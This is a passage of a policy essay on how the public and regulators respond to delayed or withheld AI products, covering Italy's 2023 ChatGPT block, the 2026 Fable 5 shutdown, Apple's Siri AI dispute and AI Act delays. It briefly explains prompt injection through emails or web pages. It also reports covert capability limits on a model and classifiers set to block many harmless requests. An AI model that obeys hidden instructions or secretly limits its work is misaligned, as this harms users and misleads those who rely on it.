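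Companies can also use surveys to draw attention to a rule's drawbacks. In September 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, published *Most Europeans Find Online Experience Worse Under DMA, Consumer Survey Reveals*, based on a survey it had commissioned of 5,000 consumers in 20 EU countries. Two-thirds said they now needed more clicks or more complicated search terms to find what they wanted. More than 40% said they would, in theory, pay extra to get back the services they had before the Digital Markets Act.

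The survey is poor evidence of the law's effects. People had to remember how well websites had worked more than a year earlier, and few could know which changes came from the DMA and which from the companies' own redesigns. All the respondents lived in the EU, so the survey could not show whether searching had also become harder elsewhere. Among frequent searchers, 61% reported spending "up to 50% more time", which could mean almost no extra time. The announcement said respondents were willing to pay but gave no price, and people commonly say they would pay for things that they later decline to buy.

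CCIA Europe released the results less than three weeks before the Commission closed a public consultation on the law, and urged officials to take them seriously. Some of the complaints may still be justified, since removing a map from search results plausibly makes a restaurant harder to find. A better study would time people on the same task with and without the change, then ask what they thought of the extra competition the law was meant to create.

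### Voting against data centres

Americans became more opposed to data centres in their own area during 2026 without becoming much more hostile to AI itself. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in summer. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and opposition rose by about the same amount among them, so the increase did not come from a change in the sample. The share who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly over those months, nor did the share who thought the government regulated it too little.

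On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' concerns.

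These votes concerned a visible harm, which is unusual for AI. A proposed data centre has an address, its neighbours can find one another, and they know which council or company to blame. The benefit is spread across everyone who uses the services it runs. A town that rejects a data centre also keeps its access to AI, because the company can build somewhere else. The votes therefore show that people will block AI projects when they can see the harm, but not that they would give up an AI product to prevent one. They may also overstate national opposition, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

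### What people say and what they use

Many Americans use AI while saying that it is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, though more expect AI to harm society than to help it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. The trend may not be steady, since the Annenberg surveys found that almost daily use fell from 22% to 16% between early spring and summer 2026.

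The contrast between people's use of AI and their opinion of it is especially clear among young people. Gallup (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025. Related research found that young people were adopting AI even as they became more negative about it.

Using an AI product and wanting a rule for it are different decisions. One person who stops using a chatbot loses its benefits and does nothing noticeable to slow AI down. This weakens the argument that the public wants AI more than it admits, and that regulators should pay more attention to the number of users than to the polls. That argument relies on a view common among economists, who often trust what people do (revealed preferences) more than what they say (stated preferences).

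People can use AI for a task and still support a rule against using it that way. If some job applicants use AI to write better letters, for example, the rest have good reason to do the same. Once everyone uses it, nobody has an advantage, and employers may have more letters to read. The applicants could all support a rule against such letters but keep writing them until the rule applied to everyone. This kind of pressure may explain part of the rise in daily AI use at work, which NORC found grew from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025.

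Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast gives up nothing by saying so, and may not have considered losing a tool they like. How people behave during an interruption, such as Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban, is better evidence of how much they want a product back, because they must decide whether to wait, switch to a rival or get around the block.

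## Measured effects of delaying or blocking AI products

It is easier to measure how often Europeans wait for AI models than what they lose by waiting. GovAI looked at 375 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) released by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to their US release. The evidence on losses comes mostly from four weeks in 2023 when Italians could not use ChatGPT, and researchers who studied that period disagree about what happened.

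### How often Europe waits, and why

GovAI's total of 68 cases probably counts a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% of 375 models is about 41 and 7% is about 26. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case, and tentatively attributed 56 cases to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that was not ready. The legal barrier was mainly data protection law rather than the AI Act, and it seems to have held back models that handle images, sound or live video more than text-only models.

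Most public information about why a company held back a model comes from the company itself, so it is weak evidence. A company short of chips may prefer to blame a law, especially one it wants changed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying launches to make a political point. But GovAI's main conclusion could hold despite many errors. If 20 of the 56 cases attributed to regulation had other causes, regulation would still explain 36 of the 68, or just over half.

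The comparison between the EU and the UK relies less on what companies say. The UK kept broadly the same data protection law after it left the EU, yet people there waited for AI products less often, and they never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. GovAI thinks this is because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, regulators could have avoided some of the delay by explaining the rules sooner, without weakening them. Language may also explain part of the gap, since a model that works well only in English is ready for the UK before it is ready for Italy.

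Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, although all were subject to the same law. About 26% of its releases were late or missing in the EU, and 15% in the UK. Its rates may be higher because it has wanted to train its models on people's Facebook and Instagram posts.

Delays have become rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. It suggests this is because companies now have experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators have clarified the rules. It also says American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation, because export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

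*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) leaves out this decline. According to the article's introduction, the study also reveals that the rules are "stalling AI adoption", but GovAI counted releases and did not measure how many people used the models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, drew a narrower conclusion in the same article, saying that policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules. The decline may not last. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, and Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

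GovAI counted a minor model's release the same as a flagship's and left out features that companies build on top of their models. Google launched AI-written summaries of search results in the United States in May 2024 and then began extending them to more than 100 countries. When CEPA ran the same search in Washington and Brussels, only the American results had a summary. Europeans can therefore miss a feature like this, or Apple's new Siri, even when they get every underlying model on time. Most people would notice features rather than models, so GovAI's figures are a poor guide to how deprived Europeans feel.

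### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and some subscribers' payment details to other users. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an urgent order against OpenAI. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates the order's other grounds, which included false information that ChatGPT gave about people and the lack of any age check. The service was meant for people over 13, but nothing stopped younger children from getting answers unsuitable for them.

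The Garante formally restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. It risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales if it ignored the order. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) quote Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, who hoped the service would soon return because young people and companies used it for work. He said Italy would otherwise fall behind every other European country.

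On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met certain conditions by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to their data being used for training, rely on a different legal basis and ask users their age. A more reliable age check could follow later in the year. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. This was a form of conditional approval, but for a product that people already used. Salvini's criticism may have hurried the Garante, but OpenAI also made real changes, so the quick return is weak evidence that public pressure made the regulator back down.

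The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media (Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025). The fine was the first on a developer of generative AI under EU data protection law (Newman, *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, 2026). The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

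According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the Italian court found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, but it did not clear the company. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* explains that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. A company can therefore change its main regulator by opening an office in another country.

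The Garante lost room to act because of a rule about jurisdiction, not because users were angry. Users' anger in 2023 did not stop it from issuing a similar urgent order to block DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025.

### What happened to programmers' work

Several researchers have used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to measure the effects of Italy's ChatGPT block, because GitHub records what each user does and when. They compared how Italians' activity changed after the block began with how activity changed in other European countries, where ChatGPT still worked. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the block, provided that activity in all the countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

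*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published while the block was still in force, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a larger sample and reaches a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for longer and found a moderate loss.

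| Paper | Developers | Compared with Italy | Time covered after the block began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | Austria, France | Five working days | About 50% fewer software releases in the first two days among users who listed an organisation; no clear effect in the next three |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | About 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | No clear overall change in output; more and better work from newer users |
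| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | The four-week block, and four weeks after it | 6.4% less output during the block |

The 50% figure describes a small absolute change in releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. On an average day, only 2.4% of the developers who listed an organisation published one, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The sample had roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so about a dozen fewer published a release each day. Broader measures of their work showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no organisation.

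In the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky divided users by the age of their accounts. Those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The improvement in accepted changes remains statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the increase in the chance of productive work is less certain. Users with older accounts closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or other tasks), but that decline could be due to chance after the same correction.

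The newer users may have improved because ChatGPT had been giving them bad code. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted the newer users.

The revision removes the evidence for the popular claim that Italy halved its programmers' output by blocking a chatbot. It would also be wrong to conclude that blocking AI makes beginners better programmers, because the newer users' gains shrank within days and ChatGPT in early 2023 was much worse at programming than current models. A developer who lost access in 2026 would probably lose far more. Kreitmeir and Raschky still conclude that blocks can disrupt output and harm society, but their newer results support this much less strongly than their first paper seemed to.

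Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge software development, because it goes through repeated cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes each week. Italians in their sample averaged about six of these contributions a week, so a 6.4% fall is about 1.5 fewer contributions per person over the whole block. That average includes people who never used ChatGPT, so if only a third of the developers used it, the loss per user would be about three times as large.

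The two teams disagree most about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. The two findings could both be right if beginners benefited at first from losing a source of errors and later missed ChatGPT's help, but neither study tests this directly. Bonabi and colleagues also attribute a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, to the return of ChatGPT. However, they compare the weeks after the block with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so something else may explain the increase.

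Programmers also had better substitutes than most Italians, including students and shopkeepers who had relied on ChatGPT for writing. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Google did not launch Bard in Europe until July.

### How people got round the block

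Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On the first working day, searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's scale, where 100 is the busiest day in the period, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

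More people looked for ways round the block, but these figures don't show how many succeeded. Searches for VPNs fell back within a few days, perhaps because people had found one or had given up. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so the block may have affected office workers more than people at home. If many developers evaded the block, the GitHub studies underestimate how much ChatGPT helped them. However, Bonabi and colleagues ran checks and thought that evasion had made little difference to their results.

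Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, studied Italians' posts on X (formerly Twitter) about the block on ChatGPT. In a sample of 750 posts, 17 explained how to get round the block with a VPN, 14 came from people who said they were using one, and 11 advertised other chatbots. One of the fastest-rising searches connected with ChatGPT was for PizzaGPT, a copycat service. Some supporters of the block worried that people would turn to insecure VPNs and put their data at greater risk, which would undermine the purpose of a privacy rule. Illegal cotton seed in India similarly escaped the conditions meant to slow resistance in insects.

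Research on internet censorship in China suggests that people try harder to get back something they have lost than to reach something they never had. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper notes that many users turned to tools that bypass censorship when the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. It also notes that giving other Chinese internet users free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself make them want more uncensored news. This is consistent with the view that blocking an AI product people already use provokes more resistance than delaying a new one, although a chatbot is a different product from censored news.

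### What investors expected

Bertomeu and colleagues studied Italian share prices during the ChatGPT block, using similar firms elsewhere in Europe as a comparison. Shares in companies whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist performed about 9% worse than shares in less exposed companies. Smaller and newer companies did worst, but the Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change. In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu used the research to criticise the Garante for acting without public consultation or an analysis of costs and benefits.

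A 9% fall is too large to be the direct cost of four weeks without a chatbot. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce their value by only about 0.6%. Investors must have expected something worse or lasting, such as years of strict AI regulation in Italy, or the exposed companies must have had unrelated problems. The researchers suggest that uncertainty about regulation may explain why the shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

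*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, studies financial analysts. During the block, analysts in Italy published fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts did, and the block also made forecasts less accurate. This is better evidence of a forgone benefit, because both groups covered the same companies and only the analysts in Italy had lost ChatGPT. The effect was stronger among analysts who appeared, from their earlier reports, to have used AI.

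All these studies draw on the same four weeks in one country, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 involved a far more capable model, but it would be harder to study this way because no country kept access to serve as a comparison.

### Large complaints and small losses

Italy's block of ChatGPT was hard to miss because it began on a known date, one authority was responsible, and people in neighbouring countries still had the service. Posts on X that mentioned ChatGPT together with related terms, such as privacy or VPN, rose from 92 a day in the week before the block to 462 a day during it. The share that Bolici and colleagues' software classified as negative rose from 34% to 61%, then fell to 36% after ChatGPT returned. People who post about ChatGPT on X are not typical Italians, and the software could not distinguish criticism of the Garante from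 criticism of OpenAI. Still, the share's quick return almost to its earlier level suggests that most of the anger was temporary.

Few critics of Italy's ChatGPT block cited practical losses. Bolici and colleagues found 152 posts in their sample that gave a reason for or against the block, and 100 of them opposed it. Only 12 of those 100 cited harm to businesses or the economy. Another 25 called the block undemocratic or authoritarian, 22 said Italy was holding back technology or falling behind, and 22 said other companies already had everyone's data. The regulator could have answered some of these objections by explaining its reasons better, without restoring ChatGPT any sooner.

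The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of the benefit that users lose. In the worked example, a regulator could use studies of output to estimate this benefit, B, and complaints to estimate w, the political weight of the loss. If it used complaints to estimate both, it would count the visibility of the loss twice. Complaints can also understate the benefit, because few people will complain when a company withholds a specialised model that most have never heard of, even if the model would have helped researchers or small companies a great deal.

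None of these studies estimated the value of what the block achieved. OpenAI gave people in Italy and elsewhere in Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training. French and German users gained this right without losing access to ChatGPT, and few of them would have had reason to credit the Garante for it.

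## Three disputes of 2026 over withheld AI

OpenAI got ChatGPT back into Italy in 2023 by accepting the Garante's conditions, and Anthropic got Fable 5 back online in much the same way in the summer of 2026. iPhone owners in the EU have waited longer for Apple's new Siri. The EU also gave companies more time to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which hardly any consumers had asked for, and banned apps that undress people in photographs. If public demand limits what regulators can do, users should have influenced at least one of these decisions. Public feeling seems to have influenced only the ban, and in that case the public wanted a product removed.

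### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, the company received an order from the Commerce Department to deny foreign nationals access to both. Officials feared a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

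Anthropic's worldwide shutdown took the models from Americans too, whereas few American voters would have opposed an order that affected only foreigners. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers and blamed the government. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law, but objected to how this decision had been reached.

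Commentators disagreed about who was at fault. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some saw another attempt by the Trump administration to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or just extremely hawkish about national security. Others blamed the company for advertising how dangerous its models were. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

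The people Kahn quotes argued about politics and national security, and none complained about work they could no longer do. Many users surely grumbled, but there is little sign that they organised. Mayer Brown reported that one customer sued. Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other businesses to adapt to the loss rather than fight it, by finding out which of their internal tools relied on the two models and considering rerouting them. Users also had substitutes, since Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 and its rivals' products still worked. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it.

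Users had more success against Anthropic itself that week. On 10 June, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company was retreating from hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Unlike the Commerce Department, Anthropic could lose these critics as customers and could reverse its decision overnight.

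There is much better evidence that the company and the government struck a bargain:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts them at more than 100 companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.
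- Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests.
- Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July.

Officials first released the version that had fewer safeguards and far fewer users. If they had mainly wanted to calm angry users, they would probably have started with Fable 5, the version the public had lost. Some users of the version released first were federal agencies and large companies, the kind of small group that Mancur Olson expected to lobby well. They may have pressed privately for its return, but no published evidence shows this.

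Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the commitments. The company will give officials early access to its most capable models for testing before release, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also help draft a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation with the government, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. The company had reasons to settle quickly. It had filed to go public when investors valued it at $965 billion, and Bove points out that few investors would like a company whose products the government can switch off. According to a Politico report cited by Bove, officials had also asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

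It is unclear whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic says that older models could already do everything Fable 5 did under the reported bypass, and that testers from the Commerce Department's own AI centre found both the original and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the technical danger alone can hardly explain the order. But this is the company's account, and the department has not published its own for comparison.

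Fable 5 refused more requests after it returned than it had before. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the ones that look dangerous. It had already set them to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. To end the dispute, it trained a stricter classifier, which interferes more often with ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

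Every request raises the same choice between wrongful release and wrongful refusal. Users regained most of the forgone benefit but permanently lost a little of it. A programmer whose request triggers the stricter filter will probably blame Anthropic, because the notice comes from Anthropic. Regulators who want to avoid anger might therefore prefer conditions that a company applies inside its product. But such conditions make it harder for citizens to tell that their government asked for the restriction, and to object if it was a bad one.

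*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The request weakens the theory that officials were only pursuing a grudge against Anthropic, although a request is milder than an order. It also meant the government could restrict a model before the public had tried it.

### Apple, Brussels and the missing Siri

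Apple had withheld AI features from Europeans before. In June 2024 it announced that iPhones in the EU would not get Apple Intelligence, its first set of generative AI features, that year, and it blamed uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The features launched elsewhere that October and reached the EU in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). In September 2025 Apple held back live translation through AirPods in the EU and called for the DMA's repeal, but it released the feature there in December. The EU had not repealed the law or exempted Apple from it either time, so Apple evidently found a way to comply or decided the risk was smaller than it had first thought.

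On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can hold conversations and act inside other apps. The same day, Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get the assistant with that year's new software, and that it had no launch date. Apple Watches would not get it either, because they need a paired iPhone that has it. European developers could not test the new features for their iPhone apps, which put them behind American competitors.

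Siri AI was still due to come to Macs in the EU. Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that the DMA's duties do not cover the Mac's operating system. If privacy law or the AI Act were the obstacle, it should have blocked the Mac version too. Apple is therefore right that the DMA explains why the Mac was treated differently, but this does not show that Apple was unable to comply.

The dispute is over what rivals may do on an iPhone. The equal access that the DMA requires might let a music app use a loudspeaker, but it could let an AI assistant read and send messages, open files and make purchases. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an assistant that reads them may obey, for example by sending passwords to a stranger. Apple says the Commission would make it give this access to any assistant on the day Siri AI launched, without the necessary protections.

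Apple proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary between rival assistants and the phone. Rivals would get the same capabilities as Siri AI, but through software Apple had designed to keep the exchange safe. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives a very different account.

| Point in dispute | Apple | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Why Siri AI is missing | The DMA, as the Commission interprets it | Apple's choice; the law forbids no new product |
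| What rivals must get | Nearly unlimited access to the device | The features Siri gets, if the user consents |
| What Apple offered | To launch at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months | No concrete compliant proposal, only a request for an exemption of 18 months or more |
| What threatens users | Hijacked assistants that steal data | A company that chooses their AI tools for them |

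The two versions of the offer may describe the same plan. If Siri AI had launched at once and rivals had received full access only after 18 months, Apple could call that a gradual rollout and the Commission could call it an exemption. They would still disagree about whether the intermediary complied with the law. Outsiders cannot settle this. The Commission's competition department refused a request, titled *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*, for its correspondence with Apple and the minutes of their meetings.

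As in the worked example, the Commission had a good reason to be strict at the start and reject a long grace period. In 18 months, millions of people could get used to Siri AI, and rivals would have to win them back. If the intermediary then proved inadequate, the Commission would have to threaten an assistant that people used every day.

Apple's security argument also has some force. In a report copied at techyes.pages.dev's *Apple europe dma siri ai*, Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, says that opening up such systems carries very real risks, but that Apple's privacy arguments do not always survive scrutiny and that British and American judges have doubted them. Michael Veale of University College London, quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Apple europe dma siri ai*, thinks Apple is making an exception to its own privacy and security rules to keep up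 in AI. If he is right, some of the danger comes from letting any assistant, including Apple's, act across apps. User consent, which the Commission relies on, does not fully remove the danger, because someone who agrees to let an assistant read their email has not agreed to let a stranger control it through an email. The law allows Apple to take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

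Each side tried to make the public blame the other. Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesman who called the decision Apple's alone, said on 9 June that the Commission would not exempt Apple, just as a police officer would not exempt a driver from the speed limit, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Markeviciute, in *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*, objects that a speed limit is a fixed number, whereas the Commission judges each company's solution as it goes along. The criticism is fair, because a company that cannot tell in advance what will comply has a reason to wait, even if it also welcomes the chance to embarrass the regulator.

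Markeviciute also complains that the Commission's three-year review of the DMA has almost no economic figures in its 83 pages. One of the few gains it mentions is a 250% increase in new users at Aloha, a small web browser. The law's main benefit, if it works, will be better products from companies that would otherwise have had no chance. Nobody can see most of those products yet, so a competition authority, like a safety regulator, has little visible benefit to point to.

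Even so, Apple did not persuade every website that covers its products. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release that announced it. The headline of van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, accuses Apple of blackmailing the EU. Both wrote for German websites about Apple products, whose readers lose more from the delay than most people do. Two websites are a tiny sample, and no survey seems to have asked Europeans whom they blame. But Culpepper and Thelen's account of platform power suggests that people this attached to Apple's products would side with the company more readily.

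There is little sign that iPhone owners organised, or that Apple gave them an easy way to do so, like Uber's protest button. Instead, Apple and the Commission negotiated directly. On 30 June Tim Cook, then Apple's outgoing chief executive, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and both sides afterwards called the exchange constructive. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, infers from the vague wording that they had agreed on very little. By mid-August the Commission had published its questions and answers for citizens, with an entry on whether the DMA had stopped Siri AI. Officials evidently thought they had to answer the public, but they repeated the answer Regnier had given in June.

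In early October, Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones and iPads. Van Genabith reports that Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, thought it would take about five more months at best, until around March 2027. Gurman also saw the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called it "very much a lobbying tactic" (quoted by techyes.pages.dev).

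Withholding the assistant could be both a tactic and a sensible legal precaution for Apple. A company risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if it launches a product in breach of the DMA, but nothing under that law if it withholds the product. Both earlier delays ended without a change in the law, which suggests that Apple tends to overstate how firmly the DMA blocks it. The security problem may still be real this time, because an assistant that can spend money is more dangerous than one that translates speech.

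Apple has some reason to feel unfairly treated compared with Google, whose assistant, Gemini, already runs on Android phones. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival assistants the same access as Gemini. In April it proposed measures that would let rivals, for instance, send an email through the user's preferred app or order food. People could keep using Gemini while officials worked out what the law required. Google did not get an exemption, so the cases differ, but a company might conclude that it is safer to release an assistant first and discuss access later than to ask for time beforehand.

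Fable 5 came back within three weeks, while Siri AI had been in dispute for four months and had no release date. This fits the prediction that authorities give way more readily over products people already use, but the terms on offer seem to explain the contrast better than anything users did. The decisions were made by two governments under different laws, and Anthropic met the American government's demands while Apple had not met the Commission's.

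### More time for high-risk AI

Regnier said in June 2026 that "EU law is non-negotiable". He was just as firm in July 2025, when companies wanted a pause in the AI Act, telling reporters there would be no pause and no grace period. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone part of the Act, and Apple may have noticed that change of position.

The resulting amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly concerns high-risk systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or marks exams, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The makers of these systems will have to control risks, check data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight. The duties for uses such as hiring and lending were due to begin in August 2026 and will now begin in December 2027.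 The duties for AI inside regulated products have been delayed from August 2027 to August 2028.

Consumer demand does not explain this well. People choose to download chatbots, but they do not choose the software that ranks their job applications or assesses them for loans. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed the models people do want. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Germans were among those who most clearly preferred rules aimed at safety. Organised citizens mostly opposed the plans, and more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions protested against them in November 2025.

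Unfinished technical standards explain much more. The Act states its duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. The bodies missed their 2025 deadline, so companies would have had to prepare for inspections without knowing what inspectors would accept. Even a strong supporter of the Act could want a delay for this reason.

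But standards do not fully explain the length of the delay. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards or similar guidance were ready, with the dates that are now law as the latest possible start. Legislators kept the dates but dropped the link to standards and guidance, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. In return, everyone can plan for a known date, which has some value for regulators too.

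Industry lobbying and worries about competitiveness are hard to separate, because companies lobbied by warning about competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Philips, asked for a two-year pause. They got delays of 16 months for some duties and 12 for others. The rules for general-purpose models began on time that August. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had blamed over-regulation for some of Europe's economic weakness, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. At the same time, the Commission was loosening rules on company reporting and other subjects, which suggests a general change of policy more than a response to AI in particular.

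Most likely, the missing standards made some delay almost unavoidable, and the lobbying and the change of mood made it longer and easier to defend. The delay looks like client politics in Wilson's scheme, because a limited number of companies save a good deal of money while a very large number of people each lose a little protection. A forgone protection can be as hard to see as a forgone benefit, since someone whom a faulty program wrongly rejects for a job in 2027 will probably never know that the program was at fault, or that a law might have caught it.

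The Act's design also matters. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* presents research by Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein, who call the recent changes a "partial retreat" before the Act has fully taken effect. The university's summary wrongly adds that a new law has replaced the Act. The researchers argue that the EU tried to anticipate harms with a structure so heavy that adjusting it to new evidence is harder than repealing parts of it. They think American states learn more by regulating one problem at a time. Their argument is persuasive on the delay. The Act fixed its own starting dates, so when the standards were late, legislators had to reopen it, and everyone could then ask for other changes.

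### The ban on nudification apps

Legislators' additions to the Act included a ban on nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image, and on AI systems for making images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

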